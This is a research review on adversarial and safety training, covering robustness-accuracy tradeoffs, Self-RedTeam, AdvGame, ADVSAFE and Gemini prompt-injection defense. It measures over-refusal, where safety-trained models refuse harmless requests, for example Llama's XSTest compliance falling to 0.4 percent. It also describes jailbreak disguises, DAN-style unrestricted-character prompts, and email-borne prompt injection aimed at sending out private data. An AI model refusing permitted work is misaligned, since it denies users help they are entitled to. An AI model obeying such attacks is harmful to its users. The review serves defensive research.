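The attacker in this older work is an optimization procedure. It makes a small change δ to an image x, within a set limit, that raises the classifier's error as much as possible. The correct label y stays the same. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L(x, y), while adversarial training minimizes the average of

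max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y).

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which training for robustness has to lower ordinary accuracy. The classifier must guess a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, the reliable feature, equals the label 95 percent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d inputs, the weak features, is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

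With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51 percent of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9 percent of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 can move each weak feature from an average of 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9 percent of the time. The shift is too small to change the sign of the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1.

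A cleverer classifier can't escape this. Consider the inputs on which the reliable feature and the weak features point to different labels. Without an attack, these are the 5 percent of cases in which the reliable feature is wrong. With an attack, they are the 95 percent of cases in which it is right, and the weak features look just as they would for the other label. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart. If it follows the reliable feature in a share q of these disagreements, then, ignoring the rare cases in which noise misleads the average,

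ordinary accuracy = 100 − 5q percent
accuracy under attack = 95q percent.

At q = 0.2, the classifier is 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs and 19 percent accurate under attack. At q = 0.8, it scores 96 and 76 percent. Each point of ordinary accuracy given up adds 19 points under attack, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier gets a better rate. Robustness is highest at q = 1, where both accuracies are 95 percent. More training data would not improve this tradeoff, because the limit comes from the task.

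### Whether the loss is inevitable

The example relies on an attack that arguably changes the right answer. Suppose the label is +1 but the reliable feature is −1. The attack makes the weak features point to −1 as well, so all the classifier's evidence favors −1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such an attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition.

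Real photographs may not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that two images from different classes are so rarely close together that no such pair appears in the test sets it examined. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust, and the paper concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

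Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to limited data. They show that even correctly labeled extra examples can reduce accuracy. In a simple version of their argument, a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the true output is x₁, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. Both inputs are always zero in the original training data, which gives no information about either weight. Training picks the smallest weights that fit, so both are 0.

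Adding one correct example, in which both inputs and the output are 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to one half each. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the inputs in later use vary independently around zero, with average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the average squared error goes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, so it rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. A second correct example with two unequal inputs would determine both weights and remove the error.

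In line with this argument, the gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as Raghunathan and colleagues used more labeled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training sets were small, especially on handwritten digits, but that the benefit turned into a loss as the data grew. Both findings can be right if the gap first widens and then narrows, as it does in a theoretical model that Raghunathan and colleagues cite.

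Extra images without labels also help. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels the extra images, and the robust classifier learns to give those labels to both the original and the altered versions. This keeps its predictions on unaltered images close to the ordinary classifier's. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last two rows are for training with 500,000 extra images.

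| Training | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The accuracy lost to adversarial training falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both methods get the extra images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced the TRADES method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide errors under attack into ordinary errors and boundary errors, which occur when the classifier is right about the original image but a small change moves the image across the decision boundary. Developers can then choose how many errors of one kind to accept in exchange for fewer of the other.

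The effect on ordinary accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the pictures, adversarial training slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 94.6 to 95.0 percent. Photographs naturally vary in these ways, so the attacked pictures were also useful training examples for the ordinary task.

### When adversarial training raised accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019) found a way to use attacks to raise classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet. Training a medium-sized classifier only on images altered by an attack lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 81.7 to 78.2 percent. They suspected that the two kinds of image were too different for training on one to carry over fully to the other. To test this, they finished the training with ordinary images, which recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 points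 lost.

AdvProp trains on ordinary and altered images together but keeps separate statistics for each in the network's normalization layers, which rescale internal signals by their average and spread across a batch of images. Altered images have different averages, so pooling them with ordinary images distorts the scale for both. With separate statistics, a large network's accuracy rose from 84.5 to 85.2 percent. However, *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp greatly increases the computation needed for training and does much worse when that computation is limited.

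A robust classifier can also be a better starting point for new tasks, even if it does worse on its original one. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) froze classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on their internal features for each of 12 other image collections. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but matched or beat the ordinary ones on all 12. On CIFAR-10 they scored 95.5 percent, and the ordinary networks scored 81.3. The lead fell to one point when the researchers retrained the whole network.

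Adversarial training usually improved the general ability of small language models. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so researchers made small changes to their embeddings instead. Zhu and colleagues did this while fine-tuning BERT-base and raised its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. The stronger RoBERTa-large gained only 0.3 points.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalized the model when a small change to the embeddings changed its output, and when its output changed sharply from one update to the next. BERT-base improved from 84.5 to 85.6 percent on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and from 63.5 to 71.2 percent on the much smaller RTE. The larger gain on the smaller dataset resembles what Tsipras and colleagues saw in images, where training on attacks helped most when data was scarce.

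*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used a similar penalty earlier in training, while BERT was still learning from general text. BERT's score on the SQuAD reading test rose from 88.5 to 90.8. Ordinary training for the same length of time raised it to 89.6, so about half the gain came from the extra computation.

### Attacks that preserve the answer and attacks that call for refusal

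Tiny changes to embeddings are unlikely to alter the meaning of a sentence, but attacks on current language models consist of real words, which can change what the model ought to do. The effect of training on these attacks depends largely on what the right response is.

Some attacks leave the right answer unchanged. Examples are the misleading hints in Seirênes and a user's confident but wrong suggestion about a multiple-choice question. The model still has to solve the same problem, so training on these attacks resembles ordinary practice at solving problems. The same applies to prompt injection if the reward depends on finishing the user's task.

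Other attacks call for a refusal. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as a scene in a screenplay, and the model should decline it as it would the plain request. Training the model to refuse these attacks changes which requests it declines, but gives it no practice at mathematics or programming.

Suppose a model scores each request for how harmful it looks and refuses anything above 2. Harmless requests score 0 on average, openly harmful ones 3, and disguised harmful ones 1, all with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses 84 percent of the openly harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones, but only 16 percent of the disguised ones. To refuse 84 percent of the disguised requests only by lowering the threshold, the model would have to lower it to 0, which would also refuse half of all harmless requests. Training can avoid these extra refusals only if the model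 learns to recognize the disguise, so that disguised requests score higher.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) treats wrong suggestions and jailbreaks as the same kind of failure, because in both cases added text changes a response that should have stayed the same. This is a sensible way to design a defense, but the effect on general ability depends on whether the preserved response is a worked answer or a refusal.

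Training against attacks that preserve the correct answer can still lower ordinary accuracy, for the reason in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of some difficult questions right on its own, and users' suggestions about them are right 80 percent of the time. A model that always follows the suggestions scores 80 percent in ordinary use and 0 percent against an attacker who always suggests a wrong answer. If it ignores them, it scores 60 percent in both cases. To resist the attacker without losing ordinary accuracy, the model must judge which suggestions to trust, so its training should include some correct ones.

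### Three ways to lose ability

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. This measures the total loss but not its cause. If a model's score falls from 80 to 60 percent, it may be answering every question and getting more wrong, or it may be refusing a quarter of the questions and still getting 80 percent of the rest right.

The second pattern is over-refusal, in which the model keeps its knowledge but doesn't use it. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found signs of this in 26 models' answers to questions about culture. On the most sensitive questions, safety training made models refuse more often, but when they did answer, fully trained models had an average accuracy score of 0.66, compared with 0.48 for base models. Models may have refused the harder questions, which would make the remaining answers look more accurate.

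Adding ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training data counters over-refusal, just as harmless seeds do in self-play. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combines 1,800 general instructions with 200 harmful ones. One general instruction asks for the steps to make tiramisu, and a harmful one asks for the steps to make a bomb, so the model can't tell from the shared wording which one to refuse. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), making refusals about 5 percent of the training data is often enough to produce safe replies to around 95 percent of toxic prompts.

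*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the sentence that declines a request from the explanation of why the request is harmful, and finds that the declining sentence causes false refusals. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and rarely made models less safe.

Forgetting is the loss of a skill itself. Training only on refusals can cause it, because the training changes weights that the model's other abilities also use and doesn't measure the effect on those abilities.

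Mixing ordinary data into robustness training can help preserve general ability. If an update makes the model worse at translation, for example, the loss on the translation examples rises and later updates repair the damage. This protects only the abilities that the mixture covers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes another option, which is to apply a KL penalty on harmless prompts to keep the model's ordinary replies close to those it gave before. Jiang and colleagues penalize large changes between updates, which also helps a model retain what it learned before fine-tuning.

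A change of answer format can hide a skill that the model still has. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and safety examples may teach them to stop doing so. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 refusals, each preceded by a short, fixed passage of thinking. Its average on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. When the model was trained instead on 1,000 examples with long reasoning, its average fell only to 56.3 percent, but it still answered 30.8 percent of harmful questions harmfully, compared with 0.8 percent after training on the short refusals. Part of the gap in reasoning scores may therefore come from the long-reasoning version learning less about refusing.

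*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model rephrased the same kind of short refusal data in its own words before being trained on it. Training on the original data lowered the model's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 81.4 to 10.2 percent, while training on the rephrased data lowered it only to 65.6 percent. The average safety score was 99.5 percent with the original data and 96.3 percent with the rephrased data. So most of the damage in mathematics came from the form of the examples.

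The ordinary data must include examples in the format to preserve it. *FalseReject* (2025) uses nine parts ordinary data to one part safety data, and for reasoning models it takes the ordinary part from a collection of worked solutions. The 1,000-example experiments in *Safety Tax* included no such data, so they probably overstate how much general ability a model loses when trained on a normal mixture.

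Training a model on its own replies can lower its general ability if those replies are fixed in advance. Han and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to ignore users' wrong suggestions. In one version, the model learned to imitate replies it had written earlier to the same questions without the suggestions. Its scores on three general benchmarks fell by 15 to 35 points, even though the suggestions never changed which answers were correct.

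In the other version, the model wrote a new reply to the misleading question at each step, and a frozen copy that saw only the plain question scored every token. Training reduced

log π(token | misleading question) − log π_frozen(token | plain question),

where π is the probability each copy gives the token. The loss on the benchmarks was then about 7 points at most. Since both versions used the model's own style, unfamiliar wording can't explain the difference. Han and colleagues instead credit training on replies that the model is currently likely to write.

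## Measured effects of adversarial safety training on language models

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues trained one model both to disguise requests and to answer them, and tested its other abilities in detail. They did this with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that could already follow instructions, using 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender saw the rest unchanged.

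A theorem motivates the method. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the judge rates every reply safe. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender to a reward of −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, which scores 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. It also doesn't show that the defender will be useful, because the safe fallback in its proof is a model that refuses everything.

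Training the defender did keep the attacker from settling on one trick. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained alone, against a fixed defender, wrapped the request in a detailed scenario in 86.3 percent of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic, softening the wording of the request, accounted for only 29.8 percent. Liu and colleagues summarize the spread as an effective number of tactics,

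2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is each tactic's share. Four equally common tactics would give 4. Self-play scored 4.6 and the attacker trained alone 1.9.

The evidence that the attacks are new is weaker. The self-play attacks had a higher perplexity under an untrained model, 24.7 compared with 8.6. According to the paper's text, the lower figure is for attacks from the attacker trained alone, but according to its table, it is for the untrained model's own attacks. If the table is right, the comparison shows only that training changed the attacks.

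### Hidden reasoning and the loss of chat quality

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under several versions of the training. AlpacaEval is the percentage of replies that a language-model judge prefers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval uses software to check whether replies follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The last two columns use WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written to look like them.

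| Training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Fixed prompts, no attacker | 22.5 | 68.5 | 78.9 | 51.4% | 98.3% |
| Self-play with hidden reasoning | 21.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 27.2% | 95.5% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 37.7 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 30.8% | 94.8% |
| Fixed prompts, plus chat data | 35.5 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 50.5% | 98.8% |
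| Self-play with hidden reasoning, plus chat data | 38.1 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 37.2% | 96.9% |

Self-play with hidden reasoning cut the AlpacaEval score from 36.9 to 21.0. The attacks probably did not cause the drop, because self-play without hidden reasoning also used an attacker and scored 37.7. Training on fixed prompts without an attacker, apparently with the same reasoning format, lowered the score almost as much.

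Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which covers harm, refusal and format but not answer quality. That can't be the whole explanation, since the version without hidden reasoning had no reward for quality either. A more likely cause is that the model had to learn a new way of replying without any reward for keeping its answers good.

The effect of the chat data fits this account. The data consists of 30,000 harmless requests with replies and reasoning that the original model wrote, so it provides examples of good answers in the new format. Adding it raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.1, but the IFEval score stayed six points below its starting level, and the attack success rate was ten points higher than without the chat data.

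On this model, leaving out hidden reasoning worked about as well for chat and better for following explicit instructions and resisting attacks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, however, favor keeping it. After training, that model answered only 52.8 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests without hidden reasoning, compared with 93.6 percent with hidden reasoning and chat data.

### AdvGame's separate models and paired judgments

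Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* against using one model as both attacker and defender. They point out that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe, and that what it learns in one role can leak into the other. Such a leak appears in Self-RedTeam's records, where Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack about 25 percent of the time when it played the attacker. The Qwen models almost never refused.

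AdvGame, which Meta researchers released in December 2025 and later revised, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. It also avoids a zero-sum reward, under which the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. Instead, AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one by offering safe information on a related subject.

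The judge compares two replies and picks a winner, and the defender learns from the choice through direct preference optimization (DPO). Let m be the log of how much training has raised the winner's probability relative to the reference model, minus the same quantity for the loser. The loss is

−log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

At the start, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With AdvGame's β of 0.1, doubling the winning reply's probability and halving the losing reply's lowers the loss to 0.63. AdvGame generates both replies in each comparison with a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights, which made training more stable.

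Training preserved general ability on most tests. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges replies to difficult user requests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama-3.1-8B from 33.6 to 41.0. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.2 points. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 69.6 to 8.5 percent for Qwen and from 58.6 to 6.4 percent for Llama.

The training also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. It answered 98.8 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests before training and 69.9 percent afterwards. Qwen's rate fell only from 100 to 94.4 percent. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was worse at writing harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, so its defender got too little practice answering them. They suggest adding such requests to the training data but did not test this.

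XSTest, a second test of over-refusal, did not reveal the problem. It consists of short, plain questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Llama's compliance on the harmless questions rose from 84.4 to 88.0 percent.

### A harsher test of Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam. For Qwen2.5-7B, they used the trained model that Liu and colleagues had supplied, and the two sets of results roughly agree. AlpacaEval scores fell by 1.3 points in one set and rose by 1.5 in the other. Instruction following declined in both, by 3.5 points on IFBench and 5.9 on IFEval.

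Paulus and colleagues ran the public code with Llama and got far worse results than Liu and colleagues had originally reported. AlpacaEval fell from 29.9 to 13.1, compared with the original drop from 24.7 to 21.4. Compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests fell to 72.8 percent, compared with 93.6 percent in the original results. Arena-Hard fell from 33.6 to 13.6.

The rerun may have started from a different model. Paulus and colleagues also tested an "abliterated" Llama, a version from which someone had removed the safety training. Their Self-RedTeam model resembles it closely on tests that safety training usually leaves alone:

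| Model | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| Abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| Self-RedTeam, as rerun | 64.8 | 60.9 |

BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems. In the original experiments, Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.4 points. If the rerun began with the abliterated model, part of the loss came before any self-play. The AlpacaEval score would still have fallen 14 points from that model's 27.2, so the starting model can't explain the whole loss.

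### What a trained attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues ran an ablation of AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B to separate the attacker's contribution from that of other components. In one run, they trained the attacker only to produce correctly formatted rewrites, with no reward for fooling the defender. In another, the judge scored each reply separately instead of comparing two replies.

| Version | IFBench | Arena-Hard | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
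|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.4 | 55.5 | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 30.7 | 61.3 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to win | 29.9 | 61.8 | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Replies scored separately | 29.2 | 56.3 | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

The last three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. HarmBench contains jailbreaks that researchers generated with many methods, and DAN prompts tell the model to act as a character without restrictions.

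The defender's general ability was nearly the same whether or not the attacker was trained, with differences of 0.8 and 0.5 points in opposite directions. Safety was worse with the untrained attacker, especially on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded about twice as often. Training against the untrained attacker still lowered the success rate of those attacks by 53 points, compared with 61 points for AdvGame with a trained attacker. The untrained attacker still wrote a new version of each request, so the defender never trained on a fixed list.

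Training the attacker therefore neither helped nor hurt. Self-RedTeam similarly found that, for each of the three Qwen models and Llama, adding an attacker changed the IFEval score of the version with chat data by no more than about 1.3 points.

Most of AdvGame's gain on Arena-Hard disappeared when the judge scored replies separately instead of comparing them. The gain therefore probably came from the comparisons, which included replies to harmless requests. The judge for Qwen was a 32-billion-parameter model, over four times the defender's size, so the defender was learning which answers a larger model prefers. Paulus and colleagues don't report a run with the same judge and only harmless requests, which would test this explanation.

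### Attacks on internal activations

Latent adversarial training uses no attacker model. It continues the older line of work that altered a model's embeddings by small amounts, but it alters the signals deeper inside the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a language model as two functions in sequence. The first, f, turns a text x into internal activations, and the second, g, turns those into a reply. An optimization procedure finds a small change δ that pushes the model towards a harmful reply, and training then lowers the loss

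L(g(f(x) + δ), harmless reply).

The correct answer stayed the same in *FreeLB* and *SMART*, but in adversarial safety training it is usually a refusal, and some tests found extreme over-refusal. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with XSTest's harmless questions fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8 to 55.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

The method sometimes does less damage. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, a publicly released version based on the slightly older Llama-3-8B answered 62 percent of the same kind of questions. Liu and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to technical choices, such as which layers to alter.

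The Llama model that answered 0.4 percent of XSTest's harmless questions answered 82.4 percent of WildJailbreak's, which are longer and look more suspicious. AdvGame's Llama did the opposite, answering a larger share of XSTest's harmless questions than of WildJailbreak's. Neither test is consistently harder, so a developer needs both.

The released model also scored only 15.4 on BBH, while other defended models built on Llama-3-8B scored about 67. Its MMLU score was a normal 67.2. Such a severe loss of reasoning would probably have lowered its MMLU score too, so refusals or badly formatted answers may account for much of the low BBH score.

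### Fixed refusals and explained attacks

In Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax*, training on short refusals lowered the scores of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models by 15 to 23 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Two ended below the ordinary model that all three had started from before they were trained to reason, and the third ended level with it. The refusals were written in advance and no attacker searched for the models' weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how much adversarial training reduces performance.

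Training on longer examples reduced performance less than training on shorter ones, but it didn't always improve safety. After training on refusals with long reasoning, LIMO, one of the three models, scored 8 points lower on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

ADVSAFE combines successful attacks with written reasoning about them. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an attacker agent disguise each of 1,000 harmful requests, trying up to 17 kinds of disguise until one worked against DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese model. DeepSeek-V3.2 then explained what the prompt was meant to obtain, how the disguise worked and why to refuse. The researchers trained smaller models on these explanations, each followed by a refusal.

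The next table shows the average change in accuracy across five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The fourth column leaves out AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points.

| Model | HarmBench attack success | Average of five tests | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −45.3 | +2.7 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −65.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
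| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −41.3 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −35.0 | +4.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −56.0 | −6.1 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −46.0 | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −40.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.8 | +0.5 | −1.8 |

All eight models became much harder to attack. With AIME excluded, all four Qwen3 models lost some general ability, and the smallest lost the most. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved, so size alone doesn't explain the losses. Shen and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models adapted more easily because they already reasoned in the style of their DeepSeek teacher.

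Some of the gains may reflect shorter answers. On two of the five tests, Shen and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, and a model that had not finished by then would normally get no credit. The training explanations average about 205 tokens, so training on them could have taught a wordy model to finish within the limit.

Shen and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on short refusals like those in *Safety Tax*. Its average score fell by 4.9 points, compared with 30.9 points for Huang and colleagues' larger model on a different set of tests. Shen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, while Huang and colleagues changed every weight in the model. The size of the drop may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the data.

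All 1,000 of ADVSAFE's training examples end in a refusal, but Shen and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. Their mathematics scores show that the training doesn't make a model refuse everything, though it could still make a model refuse harmless questions about medicines or computer security.

### Prompt injection at Google DeepMind

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a large commercial model. The attacker uses material that Gemini retrieves, such as an email, to try to make the model send the user's private information elsewhere. An attack succeeds if Gemini issues the command the attacker wants with the private information in it. Software can check this, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of what is harmful.

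Shi and colleagues used such attacks in training Gemini 2.5. They conclude that developers who make a concerted effort can do this without "noticeable degradations" on other tasks. OpenAI likewise states that training on GPT-Red's attacks left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected. In both cases, the model should respond to an attack by finishing the user's task rather than refusing it.

They also warn that a model can seem secure because it is bad at following instructions, since a planted command has no effect on a model that can't carry it out. Self-RedTeam lowered IFEval scores on every model tested, so some of the trained models' resistance to elaborate jailbreaks could come from following all elaborate instructions less faithfully.

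### The results side by side

Changes in the table are in percentage points. The last two columns show the change in the share of harmless requests the model answered, so a negative number means more over-refusal. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Model | Method | Ability test | Change in ability | Harmless requests, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
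| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-RedTeam with chat data | AlpacaEval | +1.2 | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-RedTeam with chat data | IFEval | −6.1 | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam with chat data | AlpacaEval | −3.3 | −4.8 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam, Meta's rerun | AlpacaEval | −16.8 | −26.0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | Arena-Hard | +5.8 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | Arena-Hard | +7.4 | −28.9 | +3.6 |
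| Qwen2.5-7B | Latent adversarial training | AlpacaEval | −2.8 | −10.8 | −39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Latent adversarial training | AlpacaEval | −15.1 | −16.0 | −92.0 |
| s1.1-32B | Fixed short refusals | Three reasoning tests | −30.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ADVSAFE | Five tests | −6.1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | ADVSAFE | Five tests | +4.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | Training on prompt injections | Other tasks | None noticeable | – | – |

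The results in the table do not show how the methods rank. Before either laboratory trained it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval in one and 29.9 in the other, a difference larger than several of the changes listed. AdvGame also had far more resources than Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs (768 GPU-hours), while a Self-RedTeam run takes at most about 16 GPU-hours on the same type of chip. AdvGame's judges had 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Self-RedTeam's had 7 billion.

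Comparisons that change one part of a single system are more reliable. Self-RedTeam compares its system with and without hidden reasoning, and AdvGame compares a trained attacker with an untrained one. ADVSAFE's comparison with other safety data is also reasonably fair, because most of the alternatives used the same model and number of examples.

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything in the training recipe, including any chat data or help from a larger judge. By the definition in *SAVeR²*, a run can therefore show no safety tax and still score lower than an identical run without the attacks. Safety fine-tuning does not always reduce performance, at least on the abilities these tests cover, since AdvGame's MMLU scores were unchanged and some ADVSAFE models improved. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025)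 therefore overstates the tax when it defines it as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause.

### What the tests cannot detect

MMLU scores hardly changed in any version of Self-RedTeam, even when chat quality collapsed. MMLU questions are multiple choice, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can still write a useful reply. GPQA could show little loss of ability in these experiments because the models scored only 32 to 36 percent before Self-RedTeam training, and guessing would give 25 percent.

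AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test written replies, but they measure which replies a language-model judge prefers. AdvGame trains its defender to produce replies that a similar judge prefers. Its Qwen model gained 5.8 points on Arena-Hard, but its score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, fell from 68.1 to 64.5.

Small differences on XSTest are also hard to distinguish from chance. The benchmark has 250 harmless questions, so a compliance rate of 84 percent has a standard error of about 2.3 points. AdvGame's 3.6-point improvement on Llama could easily be chance, but the 28.9-point drop on WildJailbreak is much too large to be.

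None of the ability tests for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or ADVSAFE involves long tasks that use tools, such as repairing a codebase or researching a question over many steps. A slight tendency to refuse or ignore instructions could matter much more in such tasks. If safety training adds a 1 percent chance of a needless refusal at each step of a 50-step task, about 39 percent of attempts will include at least one, while a test of single questions would show a drop of only one percentage point.

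## Which parts of a red-teaming system can be reused to build more capable models

A red-teaming system can leave the defender's general ability unchanged while its parts still help a developer make another model more capable. Some parts help more than others, because they can be as different as a file of disguised requests and a simulated office full of email.

### Attackers and stored attacks

Training the attacker seems to make little difference to the defender's general ability, which was nearly the same in AdvGame whether or not Meta trained the attacker to win. This evidence comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters.

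Whether an attacker's weights are useful for building more capable models depends on what the attacker learned to exploit. An attacker that disguises harmful requests has learned to get past refusals, but models fail mathematics problems for other reasons. A developer could retrain it to write misleading hints, but an ordinary model of the same size would probably be as good a starting point, although this is an inference rather than a measured result. By contrast, the hint-writer that Zhang and colleagues trained lowered the mathematics scores of much stronger models from other companies, so its weights could save another developer some of the work of training a hint-writer.

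In self-play, the attacker may not be a separate model. Liu and colleagues use the same weights for attacker and defender, so anyone who has the defender needs only the attacker's instruction to run the attacker.

Whether stored attacks can help build a more capable model depends more on the replies paired with them than on the attacks themselves. Jailbreaks paired with refusals don't help, and training on them often makes a model less capable. *Safety Tax* reports large losses. Questions that a model fails, paired with worked answers, can improve general ability, which is why researchers collected AdversarialQA and AutoDetect's examples. Prompt injections fall in between, because the correct reply finishes the user's task and so each record is also an example of an assistant doing useful work.

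### Environments and judges

GPT-Red's scenarios combine a planted command with an ordinary task. Without the command, a scenario still has an assistant with files, web pages or a mailbox, a job to do, and a check on whether it did the job. Developers need the same things to train agents, so these environments can also help build more capable models. Meta's bug-planting system, for example, improved its model's programming in comparable sandboxes. The effect on the defender's abilities is less certain. OpenAI and Google report no loss of ability from training on prompt injections, but they do not publish the scores that would show the size of any effect.

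Some judges are more reusable than others. A harm classifier can label a reply as harmful or as a refusal, but it can't rate a proof or a program. Liu and colleagues replaced their classifier, WildGuard, with the newer Qwen3Guard and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Eight of 11 safety measures improved. The AlpacaEval score was 33.8, compared with 34.9 under WildGuard and 33.4 before training. These results suggest that a better harm classifier can make a model safer but has little effect on the quality of its replies.

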